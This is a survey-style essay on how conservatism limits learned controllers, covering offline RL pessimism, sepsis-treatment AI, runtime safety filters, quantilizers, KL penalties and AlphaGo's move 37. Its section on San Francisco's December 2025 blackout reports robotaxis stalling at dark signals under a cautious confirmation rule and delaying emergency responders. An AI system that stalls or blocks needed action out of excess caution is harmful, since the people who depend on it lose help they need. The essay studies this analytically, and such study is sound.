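A controller that can predict outcomes does better. Suppose the plant has several learned models of the hall and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. In the double failure, all of them predict that reducing load will lose 10,000. Their average prediction for flooding is a loss of 100, with a standard deviation of 1,000. If the penalty is λ times the standard deviation, flooding scores −100 − 1,000λ, which beats −10,000 for any λ below 9.9. In an ordinary alarm, where reducing load reliably loses 1, flooding scores worse at any λ. The same λ can therefore lead to the right action in both cases, as long as the models predict that the usual response will fail in the double failure.

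### What the guarantee covers

The theoretical case for pessimism takes one line in the simplest setting, a single choice. Let b be the truly best action and c the one the algorithm chooses, and assume that every estimate is within Γ of the truth. A penalized score then never exceeds the true value, so

true(c) ≥ score(c) ≥ score(b) ≥ true(b) − 2Γ(b)

The loss from choosing c instead of b is at most 2Γ(b), which depends only on how well the record covers the best action. An algorithm without the penalty can lose as much as Γ(b) + Γ(c). Since c could be any of 100 unrecorded valve settings, Γ(c) could be very large. In a task with many steps, the corresponding bound for pessimistic value iteration is twice the total penalty the best policy is expected to incur.

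Pessimism thus greatly reduces what a record has to contain. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, sets out two conditions. All-policy coverage requires the record to include, often enough, every situation-action pair that any policy could reach, which is hopeless in a game like Go. Single-policy coverage requires this of one good policy only. Theorists measure it with

C = largest value of P(s, a) / μ(s, a)

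where P is how often the good policy would meet a pair and μ is how often the pair occurs in the record. In Che's list of known results, single-policy coverage is enough when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features and the data consist of complete runs. It isn't enough under every assumption about how the learner represents values.

For ordinary alarms at the plant, a policy of always reducing load has a C of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a policy of always switching pumps has a C of 10. A policy that floods the hall has an infinite C, which is another way of saying that overlap fails. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, observes that in most known results the amount of data needed is roughly a product of several factors, including one that measures coverage. When C is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

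The guarantee becomes much weaker when the record leaves out the best action. The same chain of inequalities holds for any comparison action, so a pessimistic algorithm still does nearly as well as the best action the record covers. But if every covered response to the double pump failure lets the hall burn, an algorithm that does the same satisfies the guarantee.

### An untried arm and 100 pulls

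Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate a drawback of pessimism with a two-armed gambling machine. The first arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The record comes from a player who pulled only that arm, so it contains no information about the second. They trained several models on this record. The models' predictions were close for the first arm and differed roughly ten times as much for the second. With a large enough penalty for disagreement between models, the agent always pulls the first arm, whatever the second one pays.

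Their alternative is Bayesian. A pessimistic agent looks for the policy that does best in the worst environment m consistent with the record, while a Bayesian agent looks for the policy that does best on average:

pessimistic: max over π of min over m of J(π, m)

Bayesian: max over π of the average over m of J(π, m)

J is the total reward that policy π would earn in environment m, and the average gives more weight to more probable environments. The Bayesian agent's policy can also depend on what has happened so far. The agent tries the second arm for a while and then settles on whichever arm looks better. In the experiment, it earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when the second arm was worse and much more when the second arm was better.

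A rough calculation shows why the gamble is worthwhile. Suppose a player has 100 pulls and ten trials of the second arm settle which arm is better. (If the second arm's chance of a reward is 0.9 or 0.1, a majority rule after ten pulls picks the wrong arm at most about 0.2 percent of the time.) If the chance is 0.9, the player earns about 90 rewards instead of 50. If it is 0.1, the player earns about 1 from the ten trials and 45 from the remaining 90 pulls on the first arm, for a total of 46 instead of 50. Trying the second arm gains 40 in one case and loses 4 in the other, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the arm is good is above 1 in 11.

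The advantage comes from the pulls that remain after the trials. With n pulls in total, where n is at least ten, the unseen arm is worth trying only if its chance of being good exceeds 10/(n + 10). That threshold is about 1 percent at 1,000 pulls. At ten pulls it is 50 percent, because the player learns which arm is better only when the game is over. It is also 50 percent with a single pull, so the player should take the unseen arm only if it already looks better. An emergency may be a game with one pull. Nobody can flood the hall ten times to find out whether flooding works, so learning by trial helps only when there is time for it and a failed trial does limited damage.

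There is still something to learn in a short emergency, because the controller can test the familiar response. A policy trained to keep learning after deployment, which Ni and colleagues call an adaptive policy prior, needs memory of what has happened so far, a willingness to explore uncertain actions, and the ability to correct mistakes. A Bayesian agent updates its beliefs by

Pr(M | D, h) ∝ Pr(M | D) × Pr(h | M, D)

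where M is a possible environment, D is the record and h is what the agent has observed since deployment.

Suppose the plant's controller has detected that both pumps are dead and assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that the load controls have failed too. Reducing load then has an expected loss of about 11, against 100 for flooding, so the controller reduces load. A minute later the temperature hasn't begun to fall. If that happens 95 percent of the time when the controls have failed and 5 percent of the time when they work, the chance of a failure rises to 1.9 percent. The expected loss from relying on load reduction is now about 188, so flooding is the better choice if there isn't time for another reading. If there is time, and a second independent reading also shows no drop, the chance of a failure rises to 27 percent. A controller with no memory would detect only that the hall is hot each time,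 and would keep reducing load.

Ni and colleagues also warn that later training may not restore actions that early caution removed, because a policy that almost never takes an action gets almost no data on its outcomes. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, particularly when the stakes are high. They note that existing benchmarks rarely test whether a policy improves after deployment, and they ask for tests in which the useful action is missing from the record. Such tests would come close to directly testing the argument against learned envelopes.

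### Where conservatism still did better

Ni and colleagues scaled the bandit agent up into an algorithm called NEUBAY and tested it on 33 datasets from simulated robots that run, manipulate objects or find their way through mazes. It achieved the highest average score yet on seven of the datasets, though the lead was statistically significant on only three. Its overall average was below that of the best conservative rival in all four groups of tasks. On one set of running tasks the gap was small (80.1 against 83.6), but in the mazes it was large (28.8 against 64.9). The results depended on the data:

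| Behavior in the record | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11 | 5 |
| Fair, with moderate variety | 7 | 5 |
| Fair, with little variety | 15 | 3 |

The plant's log probably belongs in the last row, since it records operators competently doing the same two things 10,000 times. This evidence favors a conservative method for the plant's routine work. The benchmarks don't show which method would better handle a double pump failure, because each dataset and its test use the same simulated robot and task.

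Removing the penalty also lets inflated values return, so NEUBAY needs another defense against them. It simulates long runs, often 64 to 512 steps, and adds up the predicted rewards. The estimate then depends less on the network's guess at the value of the final situation, which is the main source of inflation. To keep the predictions believable, NEUBAY stops a simulated run when its models disagree more than they do about any step in the record. Stricter cutoffs shortened the runs, and the strictest setting reduced performance to near zero on 16 datasets. So even without a penalty on unseen actions, NEUBAY uses the record to limit how far ahead it predicts. It can simulate flooding a hall, but it will stop the simulation early if the models disagree too much about what happens next.

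Adding a penalty back to NEUBAY gave mixed results, and the best strength varied by dataset. On the first set of running tasks, a small penalty barely changed the average score, while a large one lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one dataset of a hopping robot, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

Lin and colleagues found that the penalty's strength is hard to choose even for a single task. They trained conservative Q-learning at several values of α on a simulated task in which a robot handles two cubes. The policy's actions stayed closest to the record at α = 2, but it succeeded most often at α = 10. Still stronger penalties reduced success without bringing the actions closer to the record. Lin and colleagues suggest that an excessive penalty lowers values in general, so the algorithm can no longer distinguish good actions from bad, even among familiar ones. An engineer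 therefore can't find the best penalty by checking how closely the policy follows past behavior.

The usual way to choose the penalty's strength is to try several and keep the best. Ni and colleagues followed common practice and tuned NEUBAY's settings by its performance in the real test environment. At the plant, that would mean testing each setting during double pump failures. Engineers could use a simulator if they had thought to simulate that failure. Otherwise, they would have to choose a penalty based on ordinary alarms and hope it suited the emergency.

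Lin and colleagues propose to avoid the trade-off by separating imitation from evaluation. One network learns only to imitate the record and proposes several actions, and a second picks the one with the highest estimated value. Across 30 simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate of a standard method from 48 to 68 percent. But the second network can choose only from the first network's proposals, so the first acts as the envelope. If it gives flooding a probability of 1 in 10,000 and proposes 32 actions, flooding will be among them about 0.3 percent of the time, however highly the second network would rate it.

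### Doses that doctors rarely gave

Sepsis treatment has become a standard test of these ideas on real records. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) but disagree about how much of each to give and when. The AI Clinician, a system published in 2018, learned from the records of 17,083 patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the system sorts each patient into one of 750 states every four hours and suggests one of five dose levels for each treatment, which gives 25 possible combinations.

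Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system's designers dealt with rare doses by letting it choose only among decisions that doctors made relatively often. They report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of the recorded choices matched its recommendation. In the other 237, nearly a third, the share was 5 percent or less. A share that low isn't necessarily very rare, since evenly spread choices would give each combination of doses 4 percent. But a system restricted to recorded actions can still recommend something that most doctors didn't do.

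Many combinations are rare. In another set of intensive-care records, *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85 percent of the time, so the 20 combinations that include a vasopressor share about 15 percent of the decisions, or less than 1 percent each on average. According to a 2019 critique cited in *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), common treatments have consistently low rewards in severely ill patients, so a rare one can appear better because of a few lucky outcomes.

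Whether a dose counts as rare also depends on how the designers group patients, so a limit based on frequency can change when the grouping does. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated the process with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 percent.

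A common dose may also be a bad one. For *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked experts to define four hazards, such as giving a patient with very low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid. Doctors had done this in 54 percent of the recorded cases where blood pressure was that low, so an envelope learned from frequency would have allowed it. Some of these decisions may have been sound, since the patients tended to be less ill in other respects. Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Doctors had made 21,489 such decisions, the original system would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929. The penalty removed some bad actions that the records supported, but most remained.

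Later systems have taken different approaches to rare doses. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) searched a learned model of the patient, so the algorithm could explore states that no recorded patient had reached. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) argued that offline learning needs enough examples of different doctors' actions, because no further trials can correct its errors. More recent work often uses the standard conservative methods. *medR* (2026) trained batch-constrained Q-learning on data from 7,501 sepsis patients, and *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used conservative Q-learning to choose steroid doses.

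Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, separate imitation from evaluation much as Lin and colleagues do. A language model trained to imitate doctors assigns a probability to each of the 25 combinations. The system draws several candidates from this model, and a second model chooses among them by estimated long-term value, preferring candidates whose two value estimates agree. On held-out patients, the system's estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' own policy. Pei and colleagues caution that drawing candidates from an imitator doesn't guarantee that the record covers every dose the system selects. The language model can give some probability to a combination that no doctor ever used for a similar patient.

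These results are estimates from stored records, and such estimates are weakest for doses that doctors rarely gave. Critics of the AI Clinician found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors' policy. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the calculation had in effect used only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. Gottesman and colleagues got an implausibly good estimate from a learned model, which implied that no patient would die and that stays would become much shorter.

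Imperial College London has taken steps toward using the AI Clinician in patient care. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* entry describes a passive evaluation of the system in working intensive-care units. A second study, *AI Clinician XP2*, was due to run the system in real time with an estimated 64 participants from February to June 2023. Its registry entry was last updated on the planned start date and lists the study's status as unknown. Because XP2 is observational, it could show how the system behaves on a ward but would not provide a controlled test of a dose that doctors seldom choose.

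## Runtime filters trained to stay near demonstrated behavior

A runtime filter adds caution after a policy is trained, whereas offline reinforcement learning builds it in during training. The filter tests each action the policy proposes, then passes it, alters it or replaces it with the fallback. The test doesn't depend on where the action came from, so engineers can put the same filter behind a neural network or a person with a joystick. Some filters predict what an action will lead to, while others measure how closely it resembles past behavior, and one kind can accept a new action that the other rejects.

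### Predicting consequences or measuring resemblance

Many predictive filters use a control barrier function h(x), a safety margin that is zero or more when the situation x is safe. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a filter that picks the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy

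rate of change of h ≥ −α × h(x)

where α is a positive constant in the simplest version. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left.

Suppose the cooling plant's margin is 90 degrees minus the hall's temperature, and α is 0.1 per minute. At 80 degrees the margin is 10, so the hall may warm by at most 1 degree a minute. If a controller proposes a fan speed that would let the hall warm by 2 degrees a minute, the filter raises the speed just enough to limit the warming to 1. On the night of the double failure, reducing load leaves the hall warming by 3 degrees a minute, so the filter blocks that action. The filter allows flooding because it cools the hall, although operators have never done it.

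This works only if the model includes the effect of the water and the fault in the load controls. If the model still represents the controls as working, the filter allows the useless action. Unless engineers add a limit that protects the machinery, the filter would also allow the hall to be flooded by mistake on an ordinary afternoon, because a flooded hall stays cool.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, look further ahead. They give each situation s the value

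V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

where ℓ(s) is the current safety margin and f(s, a) is the predicted next situation. V is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. In one simulation, a robot arm knocked over two blocks. They had fallen by step 28, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

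The predictions come from a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded images and actions how a scene changes, so the record can still limit what the filter allows. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the filter classed situations as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision. A world model trained on the plant's log would have no examples of flooding and might predict that the hall cannot be saved. An engineer's physical model of water and heat would not have that gap.

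Other filters use past behavior as the standard. Barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations do so only in part. According to Nakamura and colleagues, engineers can learn them if they know the true dynamics, so the filter still predicts where an action leads. But the safe region is based on where the experts went, and no operator's record contains a hall full of water. In-distribution barrier functions go further by keeping the system in states that resemble the training data.

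Engineers can also train a classifier on the moments when a human supervisor stepped in, which provide real examples of what to block that a log of good behavior lacks. But no supervisor at the plant has ever judged a proposal to flood the hall, so whether the classifier blocks it would depend on which past decisions flooding most resembles.

### Unfamiliar and unsafe

A filter that judges actions only by their resemblance to demonstrated behavior passes familiar actions and blocks unfamiliar ones. The table gives a plant example of each combination of familiar or unfamiliar and safe or unsafe, where an action counts as safe if it avoids needless loss.

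| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Reducing load in an ordinary alarm | Reducing load in a double pump failure that the record describes only as "overheating alarm" |
| Unfamiliar | Flooding the hall in a double pump failure | Flooding the hall in an ordinary alarm |

The filter decides correctly in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so its error rate is the share of real cases that fall in the other two.

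Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give a good reason to block unfamiliar actions anyway. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. For a drive into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

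Their filter therefore counts a prediction as a failure if the model is too uncertain about it. Several networks predict the next situation, and their disagreement gives an uncertainty u. The margin becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where z is the world model's compressed description of the situation, κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative however harmless the predicted scene looks. Seo and colleagues set ε using held-out runs from the same source as the training data, so that the filter rarely flags familiar behavior. That procedure limits false alarms on familiar runs but promises nothing about good unfamiliar ones.

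They tested the filter in 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one:

| What the filter counts as failure | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Anything unlike successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
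| The same, with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

When the filter guarded against uncertain predictions as well as known failures, the failure rate fell by 10 percentage points, while unfinished attempts rose by 7 and successes by 4 (figures are rounded). An unfinished attempt does little harm in a block game, but in a fire it could mean losing the hall. With the cruder measure of uncertainty, which mixes the model's ignorance with ordinary randomness, the robot succeeded less often than with no filter. The filter trained only on successes was the closest to a pure resemblance filter, and its main weakness was letting bad actions through.

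These figures don't show how many of the blocked actions were good. A simpler test with a simulated car comes closer, because Seo and colleagues could calculate which states were safe. Trained on 1,000 safe drives, the filter correctly classified 93 percent of safe states and 95 percent of unsafe ones. A stricter threshold reduced accuracy on safe states to 85 percent and raised it on unsafe states only to 96 percent. But the test favored the filter, because the training drives never entered the unsafe area, so the unfamiliar states were mostly the unsafe ones.

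*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) tested failure detectors calibrated on successful runs under familiar conditions. When real robots started from unfamiliar conditions, most detectors did worse. Some marked most runs as failures, at times passing almost none of the successful ones. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Detectors with the same kind of threshold worked well after someone bumped a camera, so the size of the problem depends on what has changed.

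*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a model can also fail on familiar inputs, so wrongly accepted inputs matter too. In experiments on image datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that very good detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

Some recent robot monitors therefore don't rely on unfamiliarity alone. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines the unfamiliarity of observations with the policy's uncertainty about what to do. *EqC* (2026) judges its monitor by outcomes, so if the robot completes the task, the monitor should not have called for a human, however unfamiliar the scene was. This requires records of both successes and failures, and the plant has no records of either for flooding.

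### A filter that left a good policy alone

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether their filter would interfere with a robot that already behaved well. The robot had to lift an open bag of candy without spilling any. They trained one policy on 100 careful demonstrations in which a person gripped the bag by the middle. This policy lifted the bag in all 15 runs without the filter and all 15 with it, and spilled one candy in each set of 15. A second policy had learned from people who lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. It spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it.

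This is good evidence that a learned filter need not block competent routine work. It doesn't show whether such a filter would reject good new actions, because the careful policy was also learned from demonstrations and nothing pushed it toward unusual actions. The filter's own training data included 150 successful grasps of the bag. In the plant, the equivalent would be a filter that lets a controller reduce load during an ordinary alarm.

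The filter also had advantages that a resemblance filter lacks. It evaluated actions by whether they were predicted to cause spills. Its world model had learned from 1,000 runs of random movements and 150 deliberate spills as well as the successes. The filter still worked when Nakamura and colleagues changed the color of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. With two new kinds of candy, whose bags were stiffer, it was too permissive and failed to prevent spills.

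Even a filter that passes new actions can cause trouble through its corrections. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, found that corrections can push a robot into states that its policy never met in training. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. An obstacle always blocked the direct path, and a filter steered the gripper around it. Each figure is the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task:

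| Model and task | No filter | Filter, usual demonstrations | Filter, varied demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| π0.5, closing a drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, closing a drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% |

Every run without the filter included a collision, and no run with it did. The first column makes the unfiltered policies look better than they were, since they could finish by pushing through the obstacle. Comparing the last two columns is fairer because both used the same filter and the same number of demonstrations. In the last column, however, many demonstrations followed curved or offset paths. These demonstrations were recorded with no obstacle in the way, but they prepared the policy for where the filter would send it.

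Huang and colleagues used a written geometric rule about the distance between gripper and obstacle, so the loss of skill did not come from a learned limit. With a resemblance filter, one correction could lead to more blocked actions. The correction moves the system away from recorded behavior, so the policy's next proposals look unfamiliar and the filter blocks them too. Braking along the planned path keeps a robot in familiar states, but as Huang and colleagues point out, it can't get the robot around an obstacle.

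### The fallback is also an action

Blocking an action helps only if the fallback does less harm than the action would have done. A filter that tests only the proposed action can't determine whether it does. At the plant, if the filter blocks flooding and reduces load instead, the loss is 10,000 rather than 100. Also testing whether the fallback resembles past actions might not help, because reducing load is the most common response in the log.

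*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) sets out a sequence of fallbacks for when no proposed action is allowed. The robot first tries to stop safely, then to return to a situation where it had permitted options, then to search for a new plan, and finally to get help from a human operator. Engineers verify in advance that the stop is acceptable anywhere within the robot's operating conditions. That may be possible for a slow robot on a flat floor, but there is no safe stop in the burning hall, because the hall will be destroyed if nothing is done.

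Zhong and colleagues want designers to report how often a system uses each fallback, since a robot that stops constantly is safe but useless. Frequency alone can mislead, though, because a plant that used its fallback once in 10,000 alarms would appear to have an excellent record even if the hall burned down on that one occasion.

Seo and colleagues' filter has a more capable fallback, a learned policy that steers the robot away from known failures and uncertain predictions. They assume that the system starts in a safe, familiar situation and that no unknown disturbance occurs. A double pump failure breaks both assumptions, and the system may be unable to reach a familiar state.

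### Robotaxis at dark traffic signals

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) says a car that asks waits until someone answers. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55.

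Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more under the regulator's definition, which covers cars that can't proceed without outside help. Not all of these were at dark signals, and Waymo attributes some to congestion and other drivers. San Francisco's transportation authority, the SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company's representative acknowledges only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders.

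Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one car, but it works badly when hundreds do it at once. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. If all of them were on duty and each check took a minute, they could handle 70 requests a minute. At 80 requests a minute, the backlog would grow by 10 every minute, and after half an hour a new request would wait more than four minutes. This would explain why the cars kept moving for most of the afternoon and then got stuck. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and treating each car as independent makes such a jam harder to clear.

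The published evidence points to a written rule as the cause. Waymo says it established the confirmation protocols "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such cars are generally programmed to stop and request help when unsure. He called the episode an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Learned components may have influenced when the cars requested a check, but Waymo does not say so. The correct action was not new either, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals. The case is therefore evidence about fallbacks but does not show that envelopes learned from behavior reject new actions.

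Because people had written the rule, Waymo could explain its purpose and change it quickly. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that within three days the company announced an update for handling outages. The cars now receive information about regional blackouts, so they request fewer checks. The update addresses another blackout, but in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could block roads as well as darken signals, and the right maneuver might then be one that no car in the fleet had ever made.

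## Limits on how far an agent may move from a human policy

Engineers can also limit how much more often an agent takes an action than people do, instead of accepting or rejecting each action separately. An agent under such a limit can still make a maneuver that is rare among human drivers, but the limit usually caps how often. How much this restricts good new actions depends on the form of the limit and on how well the engineers know what people would do.

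### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the actions that people might take by some score and picks at random from the best few percent. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2016. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines it using D(a), the probability that a human demonstrator takes action a, and a fraction q. The agent keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a share q of human behavior, and samples from them in proportion to D. Its probability of choosing any action therefore obeys

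Pr(a) ≤ D(a) / q

At q = 1 the agent simply imitates people. As q approaches 0, it always picks the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

Suppose q is 0.01 and people would choose a brilliant response one time in a million, so D(a) is 0.000001. The agent then takes that response with a probability of at most 0.0001, however high its score. If D(a) is 0, the agent never takes it. At the cooling plant, suppose that one operator in 1,000 would think of flooding the hall during the double pump failure. Flooding then makes up a tenth of the best 1 percent of responses, so the quantilizer floods the hall 10 percent of the time and loses the hall the other 90 percent. If q were 0.001, it would always flood the hall.

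A smaller q also raises the cap on harm from actions that the score wrongly favors. If the harms that the score leaves out average k when people act, they average at most k/q when the quantilizer acts. With k = 0.5, this limit is 50 at q = 0.01 and 500 at q = 0.001. According to Carey, Taylor also proved that an agent with any chance of taking an action for which D(a) = 0 has no such guarantee, because some hidden harm would fit the demonstrations and make the result arbitrarily bad. Lindner and colleagues' proof about the convex hull uses the same logic, that demonstrations can't show that behavior outside them is safe.

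These guarantees assume that the score may overstate an action's value but can understate it only to a limited degree. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. On all three tasks, they did better than agents that maximized the score. They clearly beat plain imitation only with a hopping robot at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball. The guarantee applied only to pinball.

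*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone who picks an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe even though nobody has inspected the apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from, and warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails.

Critics object that an agent limited to likely actions can't do something unlikely. Nobody has cured every cancer, so the best 1 percent of human attempts doesn't include a cure. Some defenders accept this and recommend quantilizers only for tasks where very good human performance is enough.

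Another reply is to apply the limit to each step instead of the whole plan. A hundred steps, each from the best 1 percent of human choices (q = 0.01), could produce a result no person has ever reached. But the limit on the whole sequence loosens with each step, so little of the guarantee is left by the time the agent can do something really new. After three steps, a sequence can be 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 times as likely as it was among people, so the limit no longer restrains a sequence that people would carry out one time in a million.

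Designers can also take D from a model of human behavior instead of a log, since a model can give some probability to actions nobody has taken. The limit then depends on whether the model's very small probabilities are accurate, which is hard to check.

### The price of novelty under a KL penalty

Language models learn to predict text, and developers then often train them further to earn a reward. To keep a model from changing too much, many developers subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence between the new policy π and the original one, called the reference policy:

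maximize: expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the actions that the new policy takes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this quantity is

π(a) = π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where r(a) is the reward for action a and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a new action has a reference probability of 0.000001 and a reward of 1, while every other action has a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the new action has a weight of about 0.022, compared with about 1 for all other actions combined. The best policy takes it about 2 percent of the time. At β = 0.05, e²⁰ is about 485 million, so the weight is about 485 and the best policy takes the new action more than 99 percent of the time. The table gives results for other reference probabilities.

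| Reference probability | Probability at β = 0.1 | Probability at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A KL penalty is larger for actions that are less likely under the reference policy. An agent that always takes an action with reference probability p incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/p). For a one-in-a-million action, the penalty is 1.38 at β = 0.1, which is more than the action's reward, and 0.69 at β = 0.05, which is less. A quantilizer's cap stays the same however good the action is, but a large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty unless the action's reference probability is zero, which rules it out.

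*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's standard output layer gives every token (a word or piece of a word) some positive probability, so every finite text has a positive probability too. A hard limit can return when the model is used, because developers often restrict sampling to the most probable tokens, such as those that together make up 95 percent of the total probability. All other tokens then have a probability of exactly zero.

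### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Google DeepMind puts the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37 of the second game, at 1 in 10,000. This figure is an estimate from a network trained to predict human moves, not a count of how often people have played the move. Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, had the same estimated chance. A person under pressure can therefore find a move that a typical player would be very unlikely to make.

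A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have played move 37 at most 1 percent of the time. AlphaGo had no such cap, because it used the human predictions only to guide its search. At each step the search followed the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average predicted result after move a, P(a) is its estimated probability among human players, N is the number of simulations so far, n(a) is the number that tried a, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search examines a move more often, so a move's predicted result eventually counts for more than its resemblance to human play.

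*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* attributes the move's high predicted value to a network that had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself. It also raises the possibility that the search would never have tried the move because its prior probability was so low. Even a prior that only guides the search can keep it from finding a good action if the search ends too soon. AlphaGo could also try strange moves in simulation at no risk because the rules of Go are fully known, an advantage that emergency controllers lack.

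### Whether training takes language models beyond their base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to solve problems that its base model (the model before this training) could not. Most studies use mathematics or programming problems, because a program can check the answers. The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so a large k reveals abilities that a single try would usually miss.

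*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models do better on one try, but their base models overtake them within tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised first-try success on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but the share solved within 256 tries fell. That experiment had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't have caused the drop. Adding a small KL penalty barely changed first-try success but greatly reduced success within 128 tries.

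Wu and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tries and counted which problems each model gained and lost. Of 3,404 questions, one trained model solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. All eight models lost more problems than they gained. The training was still very useful. On a hard graph-coloring task, it raised first-try success from 12 to 96 percent, although the base model also solved every problem when it had 2,048 tries.

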